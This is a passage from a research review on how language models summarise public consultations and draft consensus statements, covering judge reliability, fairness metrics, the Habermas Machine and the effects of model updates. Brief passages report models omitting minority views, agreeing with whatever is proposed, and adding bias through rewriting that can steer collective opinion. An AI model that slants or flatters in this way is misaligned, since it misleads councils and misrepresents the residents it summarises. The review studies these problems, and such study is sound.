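### How reliable is the judge?

All these gaps come from the judge model's predictions. Its scores correlated with human ratings held out of its training at about 0.48 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. General-purpose models did worse. Even with five worked examples, GPT-5 reached 0.37 on representativeness, compared with 0.47 for the judge.

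Some of the remaining disagreement must come from some raters being stricter than others, though the study can't show how much. Random errors matter less here than a correlation of 0.48 suggests, because they largely cancel out when many scores are averaged.

Systematic errors in the judge's scores do not cancel out. The same judge scored all 18 models, so if it scores unusual opinions too low because it saw few like them in training, every model would show a similar gap. Zhu and colleagues found that pattern. They could check for this error without the judge by comparing ratings from people with unusual opinions to everyone else's, but they do not report that comparison.

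The judge's scores are also weak evidence of which model represents people best. Human raters scored summaries from five models, and the judge's ranking of those models on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the raters' ranking. Of the 120 possible rankings of five models, 21 would match the raters' ranking at least that well, so a random ranking would do so about one time in six. On informativeness, the judge ranked the models exactly as the raters did.

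These results apply to the ten questions the judge was trained on. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, the correlation between its scores and human ratings of representativeness fell to 0.20. A council that used the judge on a bus-lane consultation would get scores only weakly related to how representative residents found the summary.

### Equal averages can hide different omissions

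Even with a perfect judge, comparing averages can hide which minority views each model drops. Suppose ten more residents in the bus-lane consultation are worried about deliveries to shops. Model P's summary mentions deliveries but not wheelchairs, and Model Q's mentions wheelchairs but not deliveries. If residents score 0.60 when the summary includes their concern and 0.40 when it doesn't, these twenty people average 0.50 under both models. The gap is therefore identical, even though the council would learn about a different problem from each summary.

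This could easily happen with real models. Najera and colleagues found that models organised the same comments differently, and a model that treats a concern as a separate theme is presumably more likely to mention it. DeliberationBank has the data to check this, since each model's summaries have a score for every opinion. But Zhu and colleagues report averages for each model, not whether different models scored worst on the same opinions.

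Parliamentary debates provide better evidence of shared omissions. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise debates in the European Parliament. The researchers extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker and compared it with the speech. This can catch a summary that reverses a speaker's position, which similarity scores often miss.

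All five models tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. They also represented people less faithfully when they spoke in a language other than English, and represented left-of-centre parties more faithfully than other parties. The difference between parties arose mainly because the models left speakers out, and much less because they misreported them. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. Because the models shared these tendencies, a second model would be unlikely to include speakers the first one had left out.

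Zhu and colleagues also looked for an effect of position, using two models and up to 1,000 comments, and found no consistent pattern. Their result may differ from Cunningham and colleagues' because of the material. Cunningham and colleagues used parliamentary speeches, which are long, and checked whether the summary kept each named person's contribution. In a consultation, a comment from the middle of the file can score well because somebody near the beginning made the same point.

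### Do models favour one side?

Other researchers have asked whether summaries favour one side over another, whichever side is larger. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, compared 13 models on five collections of reviews, tweets and news articles, with 300 sets of documents from each. They break a summary into simple statements, and a separate model estimates how likely it is that each document implies each statement. The average of these probabilities over a group's documents is the group's coverage. It is a different quantity from the coverage in Mahajan's audit, which uses the similarity of the closest sentence. Their measure of unfairness, Equal Coverage, is the average difference between the groups' coverage and the overall figure:

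EC = (1/K) Σₖ |p − pₖ|

Here K is the number of groups, pₖ is the coverage of group k, and p is the coverage of all documents together. A lower EC means fairer coverage. If four positive reviews have a coverage of 0.5 and four negative reviews have a coverage of 0.3, p is 0.4 and EC is 0.1.

| Material and groups | Fairest model | Least fair model | Randomly chosen sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews: negative, neutral, positive | 0.068 (Mixtral 8x7B) | 0.088 (Llama 2 7B) | 0.062 |
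| Tweets: left, centre, right | 0.043 (five models tied) | 0.048 (Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B) | 0.028 |
| News: left, centre, right | 0.078 (GPT-3.5) | 0.127 (Mixtral 8x7B) | 0.078 |
| Tweets: for, against | 0.025 (Claude 3 Sonnet) | 0.034 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.013 |
| News: for, against | 0.112 (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.142 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.018 |

The ranking depends on the kind of text. Mixtral 8x7B was the fairest model on product reviews and the least fair on political news, so a fairness test on one kind of text is a poor basis for choosing a model for another. Some of the differences are also tiny and could easily be chance, such as the gap between 0.043 and 0.048.

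Randomly chosen sentences scored at least as well on fairness as every model on all five collections. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a summary can score as fair by covering every group equally poorly. A random sentence may reflect only the document it came from, which leaves coverage low for every group and little room for the groups to differ.

Equal Coverage ignores which side benefits. A model that favours positive reviews in half its summaries and negative reviews in the other half gets the same score as one that always favours negative reviews. Li and colleagues therefore add a second measure, Coverage Parity, which averages the differences over the whole collection before dropping the plus and minus signs:

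CP = (1/K) Σₖ |average of (pᵢ − p) over all documents i in group k|

Here pᵢ is the coverage of document i, and p is the overall coverage for the set it belongs to. A model scores about zero if it alternates between sides, but not if it always favours negative reviews. Almost all of the 13 models consistently over-represented particular groups. A company that summarises reviews every day would repeat that tilt across thousands of summaries. For a city with one consultation a year, the balance of that year's summary matters more.

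Among these models, which date from 2023 and 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet was the fairest on the two measures combined. Larger models were fairer than smaller ones in four of the six families, but not consistently in the GPT or Llama 3.1 families.

Compressing a model can also change how fairly it summarises. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *Less Is More?*, removed up to 40% of the parameters from three small open models and checked whether the mix of opinions in the models' summaries still matched the source. Fairness generally fell as more parameters were removed, even where the usual scores for summary quality held up. An office that tested only quality could miss the change. Those scores mostly measure how similar a summary is to a reference text, and *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries suppressed minority opinions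 despite being similar in meaning.

*REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) made summaries fairer with prompts that use frequencies, which worked best in larger models. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) made them fairer with extra training.

### Critics of AI in Canada's consultation

Canada's consultation shows which opinions summaries can leave out. Mahajan clustered 2,496 English responses about education and 2,757 about trust by meaning, and calculated how well the government's six-sentence summary of each topic covered the clusters. GPT-4o-mini named each cluster based on ten typical responses.

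| Topic | Cluster | Responses | Below the coverage cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
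| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. These totals mean very little because the cut-off is one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% of values in any normal distribution fall below that point. A summary that covered everybody almost equally well would produce the same figure.

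The spread between clusters shows that low coverage was related to what people wrote. The three worst-covered education clusters contained about a third of the responses but about 94% of those below the cut-off. If low coverage had nothing to do with what people wrote, about 16% of every cluster would fall below the cut-off.

The clusters show a more mixed pattern than the unambiguous exclusion of dissent that Mahajan describes. The summary covered sceptics of AI in education almost completely. On trust, people who wanted transparency and regulation were covered less well than those who rejected AI outright, and the official summary includes a sentence about strong scepticism. The poorly covered responses were particular kinds of criticism, such as distrust of the bodies that would oversee AI, and some that were hardly critical at all.

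The questions may be part of the reason. The ministry asked how to build AI skills and how to make AI trustworthy, so a summary of the answers has no obvious place for people who reject the aim. Any model, or a civil servant, might have left out their views.

Writing style also made a difference. The shortest fifth of responses had coverage about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones. Assertive responses scored about 0.02 higher than others. Hedged responses also scored slightly higher, which does not fit the suggestion that summaries underrepresent people because they sound unsure. Among the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 were below the cut-off on both, nearly three times as many as expected by chance. Some may write in a way that summaries capture badly, and others may have opposed AI both times.

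The first version of the audit, from April 2026, claimed that the official summaries scored below Mahajan's baseline of six randomly chosen participants, but that claim did not last. Average coverage was 0.514 for the summaries against 0.565 for the baseline on education, and 0.533 against 0.579 on trust. However, each random text was a participant's whole response, which could combine answers to three questions, while the summary had six single sentences.

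In a later version, Mahajan compared the summaries with random text of exactly the same length. The official summaries had higher average coverage, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. Mahajan also clarifies that the 5,253 responses came from 2,861 people. Low coverage was still concentrated among responses critical of educational technology and distrustful of technology and its oversight. The evidence therefore still supports the finding that the summaries covered certain critics poorly, but not the earlier claim that they were worse than a random selection.

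The audit can't show whether another model would have treated those critics better, because each topic had only one official summary, and several models and human reviewers contributed to it. Mahajan tested whether the summaries were simply too short by comparing them with an equal length of sentences quoted from the responses. The quotations gave better coverage of responses that hadn't been used to choose them, including the worst-covered ones, though their style alone probably raised their scores a little.

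## Do models write different consensus statements from the same positions?

They can, and the statements sometimes reach opposite conclusions. In a 2022 experiment, six variants of a language model each drafted a statement from the same five opinions on whether the government should subsidise house prices. Four drafts were in favour, one was against, and one was about something else. There is much less evidence on consensus statements than on themes or summaries. No published experiment appears to have given the same opinions to current models from different companies and asked the people who wrote the opinions to rate the resulting statements.

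### From opinions to a statement

Systems that write consensus statements usually have more steps than those that write summaries. In the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a group of about five people takes roughly 15 minutes to discuss a question:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
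2. A drafting model reads all the opinions and writes a number of candidate statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up paper, gives 32 as an example.
3. A second model, called the reward model, reads one person's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, as in an election. The rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
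5. The participants rank the statements that the system returns, and the same rule picks a winner. Each person then writes a critique of it.
6. The drafting model writes new candidates using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. After another round of ranking, the participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Replacing the drafting model can change both the candidates and the revision. Replacing the reward model can change which candidate wins, even if the candidates stay the same. Suppose five residents discuss the bus lane, and the reward model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly each resident would agree with each of two drafts.

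| Draft | Three supporters | Opponent | Wheelchair user | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Build the bus lane." | 7, 7, 7 | 2 | 4 | 5.4 | 2 |
| "Build the bus lane with raised kerbs, and keep some parking." | 6, 5, 5 | 4 | 6 | 5.2 | 4 |

The short draft wins if the rule picks the highest average rating, and the longer one wins if the rule picks the draft whose lowest rating is highest. If another reward model predicted that the wheelchair user would rate the short draft 2 instead of 4, its average would drop to 5.0 and it would lose under both rules. A rule that counts only rankings would still pick it, because three of the five people prefer it.

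An earlier system from the same research group, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) present in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, covers both the average and the lowest score with one formula:

W = [(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement and n is the number of people. W is the average score when α = 0 and approaches the lowest score as α grows. The researchers tried three settings of α with real groups and found no reliable difference in people's ratings, so the rule may matter less than the drafts it chooses from.

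The prompt also shapes the drafts. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) prompts for "a single, clear stance" and forbids listing several viewpoints, while *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) prompts for a statement that bridges different viewpoints.

### One model, trained in different ways

Bakker and colleagues compared four ways of using Chinchilla to draft consensus statements for small groups in the UK. Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Before writing their opinions, participants rated a simple proposition, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads". Groups were divided on about half of the propositions, and the figures below cover only those.

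| How Chinchilla produced the statement | Drafts less divisive than the proposition | Questions where a draft won everyone's support |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Prompt without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Extra training on well-rated drafts | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Extra training, then the best of 16 drafts | 65.6% | 40.8% |

All four variants began as the same model, so the range from 53% to 66% is not a difference between drafting models in the usual sense. The last two share a drafting model, and the seven points between them come from writing 16 drafts and using a reward model to choose one.

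How much the drafting model contributes also depends on the measure. When the measure was how strongly people agreed with the statements, extra training had about three times the effect of selecting the best draft.

In a smaller test with 224 participants, Bakker and colleagues did change the drafting model, comparing Chinchilla with a version that had 1.4 billion parameters. Excluding ties, groups agreed more with Chinchilla's statements in 84.7% of comparisons when both models' prompts contained no examples, and in 65.5% when the prompts included examples. These are the only two results that isolate the drafting model and use ratings from the people whose opinions the models were given.

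After extra training, the larger model won only 59.4% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because the researchers also replaced the reward model and the small model had learned from the large one's drafts. The trained small model also beat a prompted version of the large one about three times in four. Training therefore made up for a fifty-fold difference in size, so an organiser can't assume that the bigger model will write the more acceptable statement. The test provides little evidence about current models from rival companies, which are much closer to one another in ability.

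Win rates don't show what changed in the text, but the house-price drafts do. Three of the five participants supported subsidies, one would support them if the budget allowed, and one was opposed. The large model's drafts were as follows:

- With extra training and selection, it repeated one supporter's opinion word for word after a new opening sentence.
- With examples in the prompt, it copied most of a different supporter's opinion.
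- Without examples, it wrote only "No. The government should not subsidize house prices."

The last draft takes the position of one person over that of the other four. The other two drafts reach the majority's conclusion, but neither mentions the opponent's argument that subsidies would discourage people from working and saving. They also add conditions, such as having a job, that only some of the supporters asked for.

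A single draft from each variant can't show that the variant usually takes that side. In another of the researchers' examples, drafts from the same model took different positions. Three of four participants opposed a ban on smoking at home. The trained model's single draft supported a ban where children are present, while the best of its 16 drafts opposed any ban in the home. The version with examples in its prompt called for a complete ban, and three of the four participants disagreed with it. Anyone who saw their ratings would have noticed the mistake, but a reader who saw only the statement would have had no reason to doubt it.

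### The Habermas Machine and human mediators

Tessler and colleagues built the Habermas Machine from two fine-tuned copies of Chinchilla, one to draft consensus statements and one to predict how people would rank them. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view.

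The mediators were not professionals, and this comparison had no round of critiques. It was also between one system and 75 writers, who presumably differed among themselves, so it does not show how much another model's statements would have differed from the Habermas Machine's.

The study does offer a useful way to measure which side a statement favours. The researchers placed each opinion and each group statement on a line running from disagreement to agreement, using embeddings. They then estimated how much weight the statement gave to the minority:

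statement = w × (minority's position) + (1 − w) × (majority's position)

Minorities made up 29% of each group on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. This weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, so the revised statements were slightly closer to the minority's position. People preferred the revised statements in about two-thirds of rounds, so the shift did not lose the majority's support.

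These weights are averages for one system, and the line captures people's positions only roughly. Opinions' positions on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings people gave. But if researchers ran two drafting models on the same opinions, comparing their values of w would show whether one leaned further towards the majority.

The drafting model could also favour one side of an issue regardless of who holds it. Such a slant could explain why groups in Tessler and colleagues' citizens' assembly of 200 people tended to move in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers tested whether groups moved further towards "agree" when more of the machine's statements fell on that side, and found a positive but not statistically significant relationship. This is some evidence against a slant in Chinchilla,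 though it can't rule out a small one and doesn't apply to other models.

Tessler and colleagues also report that their trained Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that they prompted rather than trained. As in the 2022 experiment, training seems to have mattered more than using a newer model, but the comparison changed both at once.

### What has followed

Later work has changed the procedure and questioned the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection from Volpe, who argues that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the Habermas Machine is named after, did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. On this view, a drafting model that wins more approval is not necessarily a better mediator.

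The same model can write better compromises when it gets feedback on its drafts. In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write compromises between opposing views of shared places. Repeatedly telling the model how close its draft was to each view worked best, better than asking it to reason step by step.

*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, to save participants the time of reading, writing and returning to a discussion. This gives the model more influence, since it would also determine what each person accepts.

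AI agents simulating people may agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave agents the answers that members of 100 human groups had given to a logic puzzle before discussing it. In one comparison, the share of groups reaching full consensus was 34 percentage points higher for agents in chat mode than for people, and 44 points higher in reasoning mode, so changing the mode changed the result by ten points. People may hold political opinions more firmly than answers to a puzzle, so the error could be larger for consensus statements.

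### Three models, but different opinions

One study, *From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025), compared models from three companies as facilitators: ChatGPT 4.0, Mistral Large 2 and AI21's Jamba-Instruct. Thirty students at a Greek university held 75 online sessions in pairs, on questions such as whether patients with healthy lifestyles should get priority in healthcare. The model proposed a consensus statement and revised it until both students accepted it or the discussion ended.

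The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between each student's first opinion and the accepted statement. The average was 0.70 for ChatGPT, 0.61 for Jamba and 0.58 for Mistral. They conclude that ChatGPT was the most effective facilitator.

The three models did not receive the same opinions, because each session used only one model and the students chose their own partners and questions. ChatGPT may have had more pairs who already agreed. The mix of topics is unlikely to explain its lead, since it led on all four, but differences between the pairs still could. Some sessions also seem to be missing. The researchers divided the sessions evenly, so each model should have had 25. At two scores per session, ChatGPT's 50 scores cover all 25, but Mistral's 40 cover only 20 and Jamba's 34 only 17.

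Even if the models received identical opinions, cosine similarity would not show which is best at finding agreement, because it measures how closely a statement resembles what people first wrote, not whether they support it. "Residents disagree about whether to build the bus lane" resembles the opinions of both a supporter and an opponent but does not resolve their disagreement. A good compromise may score lower because it contains an idea that neither person had at the start. Copying also produces a high score. The house-price statement, which was taken from one participant, would have scored high for that person.

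Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles acknowledge that the measure may miss the quality of an agreement. The number of rounds is a more direct measure. ChatGPT needed at most three, while the other models sometimes needed four or five, but that difference, too, could reflect easier pairs.

### How much do drafts from one model vary?

The best evidence on run-to-run variation in consensus statements comes from Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. They represent each participant with a language model that has that person's opinion in its prompt, and measure how likely this model would be to write the proposed statement:

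PPLᵢ = exp(−(1/L) Σₜ log pᵢ(aₜ))

Here L is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the statement, and pᵢ(aₜ) is the probability that person i's model assigns to token t given the earlier tokens. The result is called perplexity. If every token has a probability of 1/4, perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and the statement's overall score is the highest perplexity in the group, which is that of the person the statement fits worst.

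Across five questions, single drafts from Google's Gemma 2 9B averaged 18.6 on this measure. Picking the best of 50 drafts lowered the average to 7.4, so drafts from one model can differ greatly.

Part of the improvement depends on which model does the scoring. When Llama 3.1 8B scored the same kinds of statements, the average fell only from 11.9 to 7.6. The choice of scorer also changed the ranking of methods, although Gemma wrote all the statements:

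| Method | Scored by Gemma | Scored by Llama | Worst rank in the group, judged by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Beam search | 7.8 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.0 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.0 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.8 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, from prompts | 17.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 |

Blair and Larson's own methods, beam search and finite lookahead, check the group's predicted approval while the statement is still being written. Beam search came second with Gemma as the scorer and fifth with Llama. Choosing the best of 50 drafts came first with all three scorers.

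These scores stand in for approval, since no participants rated the statements. In a separate check on 42 people's views of abortion, the likelihood Llama gave a statement was only weakly related to people's ratings of it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports more encouraging results on predicting approval. After extra training on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals, language models predicted their other choices better than a rule that assumed everyone sided with the candidate closest to their politics. The dissertation also tests whether statements produced by deliberation among AI agents representing Swiss lawmakers cover more of a party's views than its official communications do, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the drafting model.

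Blair and Larson scored statements that two models drafted from the same opinions, on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. The original Chinchilla statements averaged 15.7, and those from a prompted version of the procedure running on Llama averaged 9.7 (lower is better). But Llama also did the scoring, and a model tends to assign higher probability to text in its own style. Blair and Larson suggest this may explain Chinchilla's poor result, so the scores don't establish which model drafted better.

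Their most important argument is that participants' votes are a safeguard only among the statements a model has drafted. Because the model writes the options, it has a form of agenda control, like a committee chair who decides which motions are put to a vote. They prove, for a simplified version of their method, that there is no limit to how much worse off a restricted list of candidates can leave the group. Suppose two people would each value some statement at 0.9, but the only one on the list is worth 0.01 to each. The paper's measure multiplies the two values, which gives 0.81 for the missing statement and 0.0001 for the available one.

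### Which positions shift?

Statements written from the same views can share a general direction but differ in their more specific demands. Blair and Larson had Llama write statements from 41 sets of views on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. All three methods they tried produced statements calling for better public transport and traffic management, which were widely shared priorities. Only beam search included affordable housing and mental health, and only the Habermas Machine procedure included tenants' rights and support for refugees. Each method ran once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

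On contested questions, the drafting model's default stance, the side it takes when nobody specifies one, may cause shifts. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models to write about 107 issues before Sweden's 2026 election. They used 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts, and scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely in favour).

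Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. GPT usually wrote balanced text, with a neutral majority on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender.

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow the deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
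| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

If models' default stances carry over into consensus statements, a switch to or from Grok would be most likely to change the conclusion on these subjects. A switch to GPT might instead produce a statement that describes both sides without choosing one.

But a model's stance in free writing does not show that it slants its summaries of other people's opinions. The Swedish prompts supplied a proposal and no opinions, so the model had to find its own arguments. When asked for text in favour of a proposal, the models complied 83% to 93% of the time, and when asked for text against one, 97% to 99%. GPT, which was neutral by default, wrote against proposals on request 98% of the time. Participants' opinions also indicate which position a model should take, though less clearly when they conflict.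 Any default stance would therefore probably matter most in groups that are evenly split or vague.

Some of the models' apparent stances may also reflect a tendency to agree with whatever is proposed. The other five models on average favoured both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, which point in opposite political directions. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals by default. This suggests that the wording of the question could tilt a consensus statement, whichever model drafts it. Another language model produced the scores, and the researchers had not yet finished checking them against human coders.

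Other studies confirm that models' default stances differ but are often easy to change. *MillStone* (2025) found that the models it compared agreed unanimously on 26 issues and disagreed strongly on 12. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, varying the wording and language of the questions and adding arguments for one or both sides. The stance stayed the same in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. A stance that changes when a prompt contains one opposing argument is unlikely to stay the same when a prompt contains several people's opinions.

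*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) also distinguishes the opinions a language model expresses when asked from the bias it adds when it rewrites other people's opinions. In the paper's mathematical model, this added bias can grow as people respond to one another's altered messages. A small bias could therefore matter more in a procedure with several rounds of drafts and critiques than in a single summary.

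Detecting such a slant requires reversing the opinions while keeping the model the same. Asking the model to write an essay about bus lanes would not provide evidence of it. Instead, the model could draft one statement from three opinions for the bus lane and two against, and another from an equally well-argued set with the numbers swapped. If, over many runs and questions, it gave a minority of opponents less weight than a minority of supporters, that would be evidence of a slant.

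## What happens to the summary when the model is updated?

An update can change the summary even if the organiser keeps the same opinions and prompt, and the organiser may not notice that the model has changed. There is little direct evidence of how large the change usually is. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the gap between two generations of OpenAI's small model was about 70% of the gap between the best and worst of all 18 models. Organisers can test an update on their own consultation, but only while the old model is still available.

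### How the model can change

Some model names refer to one dated snapshot, while others are aliases that the developer can point to a new snapshot at any time. A user on OpenAI's developer forum noted that the alias "gpt-4o" pointed to the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" and asked when that had started (*Where can I check the model alias updates?*). An organiser who had recorded only "gpt-4o" would need that date to work out which snapshot produced a summary.

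The alias "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists six releases or updates for it between 5 May and 24 November 2026. An office that used this alias throughout a long consultation could have had six different models processing the responses. OpenAI recommends its other models for software that customers depend on. It can also update a named model without changing the name, as it did with GPT-5.5 Instant in May (OpenAI, 2026).

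Asking for a dated snapshot prevents these changes until the developer retires that snapshot. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models and three for specialised variants, but warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks. It plans to shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 Mini on 11 December 2026. In another forum thread, *Clarification needed*, a customer asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would still work after that, and which model it would point to. If an alias still works after its snapshot is shut down, the organiser's software keeps running but a different model does the analysis.

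Many offices reach these models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Customers can choose to be upgraded automatically when a new default version appears or when their current version is retired. If they refuse automatic upgrades, their software stops working when the version is retired. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default. The replacement may belong to a later generation. For example, when Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it automatically moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1.

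Microsoft also offers a router, which chooses a model for each request. InfoQ (2026) reports that a change to the router's default pool added two models and removed four, with no new version number to alert customers. Customers who had restricted the router to particular models did not get the new ones.

A new version can also come with different default settings. By default, GPT-5 worked through a problem before answering, using medium reasoning effort. OpenAI turned reasoning off by default in GPT-5.1 and set the default back to medium in GPT-5.5. If an office never chose a setting, one upgrade could have turned reasoning off and a later one could have turned it back on.

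Chat services such as ChatGPT also put their own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. If the company rewrote these to ask for shorter answers, a summary might lose its smallest themes. Organisers who connect their own software to a model usually write these instructions themselves, but an upgrade can still matter. For example, GPT-6.2 changed how OpenAI's service handles the field that holds the instructions.

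### Why a fixed snapshot still varies

Customers can't always set the temperature to zero to stop the random choice of words. GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't let them set it at all.

Even at a temperature of zero, rounding can make runs differ. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order of the additions. The tiny difference that results can change the next word if two words are almost equally likely. Every later word depends on that one, so a summary that begins "Most residents support" may develop differently from one that begins "Residents are divided".

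Changes to the servers could have the same effect. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the software that runs it, without changing the model's parameters. Such a change could alter the rounding, and so occasionally change an answer, even when the snapshot stays the same.

Variation between runs can be small when the task is narrow. When Najera and colleagues had models sort comments into 17 categories, the entropy of each model's counts had a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.05 bits over ten runs. They kept the model versions fixed and caution that updates may change the models' behaviour. Free-form summaries leave more room for chance, so an organiser can't use this figure to judge an update.

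### What a comparison of two generations shows

In a 2023 post quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI said it let customers stay on a particular snapshot because a new model might do worse on some tasks even if most of its scores had improved.

Using the DeliberationBank collection, Zhu and colleagues gave opinion summaries by GPT-4o Mini an average score of 0.571 and those by its successor, GPT-5 Mini, 0.622. The increase is about 0.4 of a step on the raters' five-point scale and far larger than the margins of error of 0.003 and 0.004. GPT-4o Mini ranked near the bottom of the models tested and GPT-5 Mini ranked first, so an automatic upgrade could matter about as much as switching to another company's model.

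These are two separately trained models, though, and two snapshots of one model may differ much less. The scores also come from a judge model and combine representativeness with three other qualities.

An update can raise the average representativeness score while making the summary less representative of some respondents. Suppose an update raises the score of the sixty bus-lane supporters from 0.60 to 0.70, leaves the thirty opponents at 0.60, and lowers the ten wheelchair respondents from 0.50 to 0.35. The average rises from 0.59 to 0.635. An organiser who looked only at the average would approve the update, even though it made the summary worse for the wheelchair respondents, who were already the least well represented.

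### Could new rules of behaviour change a summary?

Developers also revise the rules they want their models to follow. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it bases the rules on five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and drops much of its detailed guidance on style. Anthropic also revised the constitution it uses in training. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), it replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why its model should act in certain ways, though it keeps some firm rules.

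Such revisions could plausibly affect opinion summaries, though this is only a hypothesis. If the prompt requests "the main positions", a model trained to look for the purpose behind an instruction might add the wheelchair question because a council would want to know about it. Another might follow the wording literally and cover only the two largest groups. Rules about avoiding harm could lead a model to soften an angry comment until the complaint is hard to recognise. Looser style rules could change the length of a summary and therefore how many themes fit.

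A developer could test how a revision to a model's rules affects its summaries by training two copies of the model that differ only in those rules. Organisers can't do that, but they can compare the model from before the revision with the one from after it. This measures the combined effect of everything that changed, so it can't isolate the effect of the rules from that of other training.

### How to test an update

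If the city has to move its bus-lane analysis from an old model snapshot to a new one, it can summarise the same opinions several times with each, using the same prompt and settings. It should alternate between the snapshots so that a change on the servers doesn't affect only one of them.

The permutation test for two models also works for two snapshots. The city reassigns the labels "old" and "new" in every possible way and recalculates the excess, which is the average distance between snapshots minus the average distance within them. The p-value is the share of all labelings, including the real one, whose excess is at least as large as that of the real labeling.

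With n runs of each snapshot, the number of possible labelings is

(2n)! / (n!)²

Swapping all the "old" and "new" labels leaves the excess unchanged, so at least two labelings always share the highest value. This limits how small the p-value can be.

| Runs of each snapshot | Possible labelings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 2/70 ≈ 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 2/252 ≈ 0.008 |
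| 10 | 184,756 | 2/184,756 ≈ 0.00001 |

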